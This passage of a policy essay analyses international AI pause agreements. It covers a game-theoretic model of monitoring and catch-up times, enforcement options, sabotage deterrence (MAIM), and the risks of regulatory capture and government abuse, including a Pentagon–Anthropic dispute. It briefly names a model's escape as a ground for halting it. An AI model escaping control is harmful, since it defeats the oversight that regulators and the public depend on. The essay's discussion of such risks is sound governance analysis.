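The last column changes the problem more. Here a country races only if it expects its rival to race, and otherwise prefers to hold back. Inspectors who could show each side that the other was complying might then be enough to make the agreement hold. In the ordinary race, the agreement would also need penalties, because a government that knew its rival was complying would still want to cheat.

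Each country can influence what the other expects. By racing, it may convince a rival that would have held back that restraint is hopeless.

### How long a cheat needs to catch up

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how much monitoring an agreement needs if both sides face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In Gan's scenario, a leading country and a follower agree to stop making AI more capable while they continue safety research, but the follower secretly resumes capabilities work.

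The follower can advance through its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done. As the gap narrows, there is less left to learn from the leader, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research, which is slower. A halted leader therefore stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests.

In a simplified version with constant research speed, the time the follower needs to catch up is

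T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Here G is the gap in capability, a is how much the follower's own research adds each month, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning. A follower that is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up must be getting about 80% of its initial progress from the leader. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, the figure is 81%. Nobody has measured this percentage. Gan inferred it from the six-month and 12-month figures, which are the AI Futures Project's judgements.

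The response window is the time available for the leader to discover the breach and restart its own work before the follower catches up. If restarting takes no time, the window is 12 months at the start of the pause.

The window shrinks even if both countries keep their promises, because they go on installing chips while their AI stays at the same level. A country that cheats later can therefore use more computing power. The follower would need 8.61 months to catch up if it started cheating a year into the pause, and 5.74 months if it started after two years. This means an inspection standard that was good enough on the first day can fail later. Suppose the monitor promises to detect any breach within a year. If a follower starts cheating at month 12 and the monitor finds out ten months later, the monitor has kept its promise, but the follower has already overtaken the leader.

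### When monitoring stops being worth its price

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. If the monitor catches a cheat in time, the other country resumes development and both end up racing.

Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught within the window reaches 32%. A cheater then expects 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from complying. With a 12-month window, monitoring must be good enough to find an ongoing breach after 31 months on average. A shorter window costs more to monitor because monitors must reach the same 32% chance of detection in less time.

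Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement, which is 1.5 (2.5 minus 1.0). At the price Gan assumes, the most monitoring either country will buy has a 32% chance of detecting cheating within 6.89 months. The follower's window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth, so both countries would rather race.

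| Change to the assumptions | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
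| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The model's range ends at 31.8 months, when so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement needs a 13.8-month window, but the window is only 12 months on the first day.

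Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. In Gan's example, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%. Both countries then have more to lose by cheating and are willing to pay more for monitoring, so they can accept a shorter window, of 5.44 months.

The 32% standard makes cheating unprofitable for a government that calculates as the model assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that chance to 10% with a 12-month window would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for. The agreement is therefore vulnerable to a leader who misjudges the odds or cares unusually strongly about winning.

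### How far to trust the dates

Gan presents all these dates as illustrations rather than forecasts. There is no evidence for how much the countries value survival and control of the future, and the price of monitoring is also an assumption. The finding that growing compute shortens the window is more reliable than any particular month.

The growth of compute is one input that can be checked. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, but by Epoch AI's figures, the world's AI computing capacity takes a little under nine months to double. Over a two-year pause, compute would grow about sevenfold at the measured rate and sixteenfold at the assumed one. Using a nine-month doubling time in Gan's equations, with the same 12-month window at the start, moves the last date from month 18.9 to roughly month 26. However, the result depends on how fast the follower's own compute grows, and the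 measured figure is for the whole world.

A treaty could also limit that growth. If neither country added chips during the pause, the window in the model would not shrink. Restricting new chips could therefore make a long pause easier to maintain, as well as making hidden training runs harder.

The assumed 12-month catch-up time matters even more. Scher and colleagues estimate only about six months for the nearest Chinese company. That is less than the 6.89-month window needed at Gan's baseline price, so the agreement would fail on its first day. At half the price, it would need only 3.45 months and could begin. The smaller the gap between the United States and China, the more an agreement depends on cheap monitoring. Plan A, with its five-year pause, would need several of the assumptions to be more favorable than Gan's baseline.

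In the model, being overtaken also counts as a defeat, which may be too pessimistic. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. Cheating decides the outcome only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something important.

Other simplifications make an agreement look easier than it would be. Every finding in the model is true and public, so no government has to decide whether to believe an ambiguous one. The model counts only the resources that monitoring uses, although a government may object more to revealing its secrets. It also includes only two countries, and Barnett warns that agreement will be harder if AI development spreads to more states, or if fewer states align themselves with Washington or Beijing.

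### Responding to a breach

Detecting a breach deters nobody unless something follows. The possible responses, from the mildest to the most severe, are:

| Response | What it can achieve | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Clears up honest mistakes | A guilty government delays the visit while it continues training |
| Publicity | Turns other countries against the violator | The accuser has to reveal how it knows, or nobody believes it |
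| Loss of chips or trade | Slows the violator and makes cheating expensive | Installed chips keep working, and sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them |
| Resumed development | Denies the violator its lead | It restarts the race that the agreement was meant to prevent |
| Sabotage or force | Can stop the project itself | The violator may retaliate, possibly with nuclear weapons |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing an AI agreement. They start with severe economic sanctions, and add that penalties would have to be very strong and might have to apply to quite small violations. Careful developers are usually at a disadvantage, but strong penalties could reverse this by leaving developers who break the safety rules worse off than those who follow them.

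Responding to a suspected violation also takes time. Suppose inspectors need one month to get into a suspicious site, governments argue about the results for two months, and sanctions need another three to have any effect. Those six months are longer than the response window in Gan's model two years into a pause. Governments would do better to agree beforehand on a deadline for each step, and to shorten the deadlines as the pause goes on.

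Restricting the violator's supplies can provide some of that time. In Gan's simulations, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might do, adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months. Protecting model weights and research secrets could therefore gain more time than banning chip sales, though Gan does not estimate what either would cost.

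#### When the threat to restart is not believable

The threat to resume development works only if the violator believes it. In Gan's baseline, a country that discovers a breach gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so it restarts. But if its leaders think a race would probably end in catastrophe, they might prefer to let the rival win, and the rival would know this.

Gan tests this case with the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a full-speed race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a complete 36-month pause carries 2.3%. At first, no amount of monitoring deters cheating, because nobody believes the leader would respond by restarting the race. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make that threat believable. The agreement can hold from then until month 10.4, when the shrinking window ends it.

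Lower risks don't solve the problem either. If a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat to resume it is believable from the first day, but the agreement is worth so much less that neither country will pay for the monitoring beyond month 0.1. An agreement enforced only by that threat works only if governments fear the race enough to sign but are still willing to restart it.

Barnett accepts that leaders may be unwilling to attack another country's AI projects, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the agreement. Leaders who think a race would be suicidal have little reason to join one, but a strong reason to stop it.

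### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (the former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each major power would threaten to disable any rival project that looked likely to produce superintelligence and give its owner overwhelming power. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War, in which a country would retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, however, a country would act before its rival had finished building the system.

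*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage could escalate, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Ideally, governments would restrain their own projects to avoid provoking an attack, and no sabotage would take place.

#### The case for it

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states will want to sabotage rivals' superintelligence projects whether or not anyone adopts its deterrence plan. Russia would not rely on an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully, and intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks against them. The plan is meant to make this behaviour more predictable by having governments explain what would provoke them and escalate in steps.

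The threat is credible for now because AI projects are vulnerable. Data centres are large, hot and hard to put underground. Laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The most important red line would be a project in which a huge number of AI systems develop their successors without people.

Critics object that sabotage would leave a government little worse off than obeying, since it loses its project either way. A determined government might therefore risk being sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow such a government, because it would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres. If it meanwhile refused all negotiation, its rivals would also learn what it intended.

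Some advocates of deterrence see it as a route to a treaty. States rarely accept inspectors without a strong reason. Fear of sabotage could be one, because a government that lets inspectors in can show that its data centres are not worth attacking.

#### Escalation

Milder forms of sabotage may stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that important AI projects will become better protected, perhaps by using AI to find and repair their own weaknesses. Even in open wars, cyberattacks have seldom severely damaged their intended targets. If cyberattacks stopped working, a government that wanted to halt a rival's project might have only missiles left, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons.

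Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that either rival would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over computing that looks harmless. Yet the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. An attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

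Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an open race would cause the same tensions, with fewer means of managing them. That is a fair reason to prefer the plan to an open race, but a weaker reason to prefer sabotage to an agreement with inspections.

#### Mistaken accusation

A government has to decide whether to attack while unsure what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Underestimating a rival is just as possible. Senior American officials said that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025 because it had needed much less hardware than comparable American models.

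False alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is running a forbidden project, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90% of the years when it is and in 10% of the years when it isn't. Only about a third of their alarms would be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that had no forbidden project.

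Each side would also know that the other might make this mistake. AI Frontiers warns of a spiral in which a country attacks first because it expects an attack on its own project. Spying on a rival's progress could also help a country copy the rival's work, which would speed up the race.

The plan also requires enough time to respond. One critic, David Abecassis, argues that AI could improve itself in days or weeks, which would be too fast for anyone to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and the plan depends on that slower estimate. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that the plan also assumes outsiders can observe a stage of progress at which stopping the project would prevent superintelligence. As AI gets cheaper to build, there may be no large data centre left to observe or attack.

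Deterrence by sabotage could therefore delay a dangerous project, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement. It is easier to defend as the last penalty under an agreement, after inspectors have seen the evidence and the accused government has had a chance to answer.

### The objection about losing the lead

Many people oppose restraint because they think it would let a less careful rival take the lead. This is a serious objection to stopping alone, but a much weaker one to a joint agreement that both sides can check, because both stop at once and the leader stays ahead.

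Some people go further and want the careful country to race so that it has enough of a lead to slow down later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that America could "cash in" part of its lead to work on safety at the crucial moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first, that America could then impose its terms without unacceptable harm, and that the American government would give up part of its lead for safety when the time came.

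A race also makes it harder for a careful developer to act safely. Much of safety research is testing whether a system is dangerous, and a finding of danger is of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling too far behind.

#### When one country's slowdown makes things worse

Gan's model supports part of the objection. In its scenario, a race at full speed has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues safety research, the risk falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% for a joint pause of the same length. But the leader cannot pause for longer without being overtaken. A joint pause can continue, and extending it to 24 months lowers the risk to 7%.

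Other slowdowns raise the risk to the world if only the leader adopts them. One is a ceiling on monthly risk, which requires the leader to slow down whenever its work becomes too dangerous. Another is a lag, which requires its researchers to use an older model to develop the next one. Without a rival, the ceiling would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the lag would lower it to 68%. With a rival racing, the ceiling raises the chance of catastrophe somewhere in the world from 80% to 97%, and the lag raises it to 87%.

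Both rules slow the leader late, when its systems are already very capable. This gives the follower time to build equally capable systems with less safety research behind them. Spreading the slowdown over the whole period works better. If the leader devotes 5% of its compute to making AI more capable and 25% to safety throughout, the risk falls to 41%.

The waiting period in Amodei's plan resembles the lag, and it could have the same drawback if only American companies observed it. Gan did not test that proposal.

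These results depend on the assumption in Gan's main version that the first country to reach the most advanced AI removes the danger from the other's project. If both projects continue to the end instead, the risk is 99% in a full-speed race, 99% with the ceiling and 97% with the lag. In that version, a slowdown by the leader does not increase the risk, but even a 12-month pause leaves it at 94%.

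The leader can reduce that risk by sharing what it learns about safety. If the follower adopts half of the leader's progress, the 94% falls to 47%. No government benefits when its rival loses control of an AI system, so even hostile states have a reason to share such knowledge. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that help prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

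## Preventing abuse and capture of the controls

An official who can stop a dangerous AI project can also stop a harmless one, perhaps because it competes with a friend's company or because its owner has criticised the government. This is the main principled objection to controlling AI developers, and even people who think AI is very dangerous have reason to take it seriously.

The objection combines four worries, which need different remedies. Large companies may shape the rules so that smaller rivals can't meet them. Companies may lobby until the rules are too weak to restrain anyone. Governments may use safety powers for political or military ends. Even honest officials may leave very few people in control of the most powerful AI.

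### Rules that keep out smaller rivals

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the agency that regulates it. One American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never let a new airline into the group of major carriers, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he argues that tests and audits are fixed costs that a large laboratory with one family of models can afford but businesses running many small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion and half the revenue of one earning $20 million.

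Sacks also objects to the threshold that he says Anthropic's lobbyists want. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts it at 10^25 FLOP, about a hundredth of the 10^27 that Sacks associates with leading models. In a post quoted in OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, he argues that a startup that fine-tuned an open model at that threshold would presumably take on every duty in the law.

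Amodei's plan covers only frontier companies, and Anthropic's policy framework from June sets numerical thresholds for coverage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the rules would apply only to developers of very large models that also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A startup earning $20 million would be exempt whatever model it fine-tuned. If Congress kept those financial tests, Sacks would be mostly wrong about startups, but he would have a much better case against a law that used only the compute threshold.

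In September Sacks told Amodei and Altman that they could slow down without anyone's permission, since their two companies were the frontier. In the same post, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he warned them against forming a cartel and said that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". On voluntary restraint, Amodei answers that only a law can make every company comply. He is probably right, because a company that slows down alone may be overtaken by a less careful one. Sacks's complaint about METR is stronger, because financial ties are a good reason for a public body to choose the evaluators, even though they don't show that an evaluator's findings are wrong.

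Some people who want regulation share the suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good argument for letting Congress write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary.

### Companies that weaken the rules

The bill that Anthropic circulated privately is better evidence for the opposite worry, that companies will make the rules too weak. Under the leaked draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model. The judge would have to consider how a stop might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't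 mention the harm from leaving the model running.

The grounds for a stop were also narrow. According to Baker Botts, the risk would have to be near-term and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape. No incident that the leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused damage on that scale.

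Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse". He also accepted that the draft bill needed changes, including to its limits on state law. Mowshowitz, who includes the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), takes the danger of abuse seriously but thinks the company put its business interests first.

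Companies also try to influence who writes the laws. By late 2025, technology firms had put more than $100 million into super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections, according to tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*. Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, almost three times as much as in the quarter before and nearly as much as the maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53. OpenAI, Meta and Google each spent more. In February 2026, Meta launched two more super PACs for state politics, as Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* reports. These figures predate the main 2026 campaign, so the full total must be higher.

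It is difficult to show that such spending changed a particular law. The White House said it was "categorically opposed" to a modest transparency bill in Utah, although a Republican had sponsored it and AI companies did not seem very worried. Transformer cites a poll in which 89% of Trump voters and 95% of Harris voters wanted Congress to put child safety ahead of the industry's growth. Rules can therefore be weak because officials dislike regulation, even when companies do little to oppose them.

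The side with more money doesn't always win. Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan in November after proposing an agency that could inspect AI labs, block releases and order a shutdown.

### Governments that use safety powers for other ends

Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports Sacks's prediction that model approval would turn into censorship. He expects that a federal department would review each frontier model and delay its release until the developer dealt with officials' concerns, which would come to include "disinformation". This could happen, because developers decide how their models answer political questions, and a company that loses money every day its model is delayed has a strong reason to make the model give the answers officials want. A law could reduce the danger by listing the only grounds for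 refusing approval, such as help with biological weapons, and leaving opinions off the list.

So far, the evidence of arbitrary power comes from the administration that Sacks advises. Anthropic says the June order against its models came with about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that the government lifted that restriction and the one on OpenAI through informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. The administration has also refused to release information on its framework for testing models, so outsiders can't tell whether it applies the same standard to every company.

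#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an example of a government pressing a developer to remove restrictions. The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 and gave Anthropic a $200 million contract in July. In September 2025, the department insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

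The talks failed. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Amodei accepts that the military, not a private company, must make operational decisions, but he argues that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

On 4 March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The label, which usually applies to companies linked to foreign adversaries, bars defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

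In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and ruled that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. The designations rest on different laws, so the California ruling did not remove the second one.

The appeals court's reasoning could affect many other companies. The law the court applied covers the risk that someone might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority took "manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling, so a supplier's motives don't matter. Under that reading, a company could count as a risk for limiting how the military uses its product, even if it means no harm. The majority also excused the department for not following the required procedure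 before the designation, reasoning that this would not have changed the decision.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

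The Pentagon's best argument is that an elected government should decide how its armed forces operate. A supplier that could restrict a model might also interfere with a military operation. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker one for barring every contractor from using Claude in defence work. The department can answer that contractors' systems are used in the same operations.

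Most proposals for developer control assume the government will be more cautious than the company. In this case, the government wanted to remove two limits that the company wanted to keep. A law that gives officials power over AI developers should therefore also restrict what officials can make developers do.

### Advanced AI in few hands

Control can concentrate power even if nobody abuses it. If an agreement allows only a few projects to build the most capable AI, whoever runs them gains an advantage over everyone else. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that having fewer projects means fewer chances of an accident or misuse, but that someone malicious might seize one of the few remaining systems and gain power that others could never undo.

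Governments have an additional temptation to abuse the controls. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that a president depends on soldiers and civil servants, whose values and interests often differ from the president's. They can refuse an order, delay it or tell the public about it. Replacing them with obedient AI systems would remove much of that check.

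The investor Marc Andreessen claims that Biden administration officials told him that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government" and that he should not fund AI startups. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) repeats his account, which is one side's memory of private meetings.

Control of AI would tend to concentrate even without regulation, because the developers who can afford the most chips can build the most capable models. A rule could increase or reduce that concentration, depending on its design.

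| Rule | Likely effect on concentration |
|---|---|
| A pause for every leading developer | Less, because others catch up |
| A pause for only some leading developers | More, because the rest pull further ahead |
| The same audit costs for every developer | More, because small firms can't afford them |
| Duties only for developers with high revenue or spending | Less, because small firms avoid the cost |
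| Slower growth in the supply of chips | Less, if it reduces the advantage of the biggest buyers |
| A ban on publishing model weights | More, because users depend on the companies that keep them |

The rules that spread advanced AI more widely also give regulators more developers to watch. If each developer has a 1% chance of a breach per year, as assumed earlier, cutting the number from ten to five would raise the chance of a decade without a breach from 37% to 61%. A government can reduce this conflict between wide access and oversight by limiting who may build the most dangerous systems while letting many people use, study and adapt the safer ones.

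### What strict controls would cost

#### Open research

Small developers often start from a model that someone else has published. Sacks cites Thinking Machines and Cursor, two American companies that built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. He warned in July that treating Chinese models as stolen property would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). Safety advocates reply that anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Both are right, so the decision to restrict an open model should depend on what that model can do.

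#### Privacy

Reading what people ask an AI model can reveal their illnesses, legal troubles and political opinions, while counting chips reveals little about anyone's private life. The plan Barnett describes requires reading people's queries only if somebody develops a catastrophically dangerous model, so people who care about privacy have a reason to support early limits on training. Restrictions on research, such as regular interviews with scientists, would be more intrusive.

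#### Smaller countries

The June order against Anthropic targeted foreigners and showed other countries how suddenly they could lose access to American AI. Mowshowitz thinks the order permanently damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could leave other countries in a similar position for decades, bound by limits they had no part in setting and relying on AI services that either power could withdraw.

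#### Delayed benefits

Sacks calls pre-release testing a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He points out in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) that regulators of medicines and aircraft take years to approve new products. Amodei does not deny that delay leads to deaths. He writes in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

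The disagreement depends on how high people think the risk of human extinction is and how much a delay would reduce it. As a rough calculation, about 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent a third of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 20 million more deaths. That is 0.25% of the 8 billion people now alive, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who thinks the risk is about 10% could easily believe that a well-used year would do this, but someone who thinks it is 0.1% could not. On either view, a queue that delayed AI without making anyone safer would only add deaths.

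### Safeguards on the controllers

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Secret demands and different treatment of similar models | The wording is too vague to limit anyone |
| Time limits | Emergency orders that become permanent | Officials renew them automatically |
| Appeal to an independent court | Orders based on politics or poor evidence | Judges defer to claims of national security |
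| Separate bodies for evaluation and promotion | Approval of a risky model to help the industry | The same minister controls both bodies |
| International staff | Use of inspections to help one country | Inspectors secretly work for their own governments |
| Shared access to benefits | Resentment that leads excluded countries to build their own systems | The supplier cuts off access in a dispute |
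| Legislative consent for major government uses of AI | Replacement of officials who might refuse illegal orders | The ruling party approves everything |

An authority can publish its criteria without publishing its test questions, which developers could otherwise train their models to pass.

The hardest choice is whether a company should be able to appeal before a stop takes effect. Anthropic's draft would have a judge review the order first. Mowshowitz argues that the government should be able to take a frontier model down at once and then quickly defend the decision in court, because some mistakes with AI are permanent. A good compromise would let an official stop a model immediately, but end the order after two weeks unless a judge had confirmed it. A company stopped by mistake would then lose two weeks of business, which is less serious than a dangerous model escaping during a delay.

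The Pentagon case shows why automatic expiry matters. Anthropic's right to notice gave it little protection once the judges decided that violating that right had made no difference. When an order expires automatically, the government has to justify it again to keep it in force, and the company can be free of it without winning a lawsuit.

American nuclear regulation offers a precedent for separating evaluation from promotion. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. The three main AI bills in Congress would put the new regulator inside the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

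International staff would reassure countries that fear spying, but only if the staff's home governments didn't try to use them for intelligence. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Inspectors of AI data centres would see more valuable secrets, so the inspection equipment should reveal as little as possible, even to honest staff.

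Sharing the benefits of AGI gives countries without advanced AI a reason to accept limits. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* suggests that the United States and China could promise to share the civilian products of AGI with countries that agreed not to build it. The promise would be more believable if several countries hosted the data centres, so that no single government could turn off the service.

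### Recognising capture and abuse

A captured authority raises costs for newcomers but rarely stops the largest companies. Years may pass without any new developer being approved, as happened with airlines. Senior officials may come from the companies they regulate and later return to them, and evaluators who report serious problems may stop getting work.

When a government is abusing its powers, its orders follow political disputes more closely than test results. Officials may lift a restriction after private talks without publishing what changed, or ask a developer to alter a model's political answers. The United States showed some of these signs in 2026. There is less evidence of regulatory capture at the federal level, mainly because the federal government has hardly any binding regulation of frontier AI.

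A reader could also use an authority's published decisions to test for favouritism. Suppose it approved 18 of 20 applications from large companies and only 6 of 20 from newcomers. The newcomers may have done worse safety work, so the reader would need to compare models that got similar results from the same outside evaluators. If the large companies still won approval far more often, the authority would probably be protecting them.
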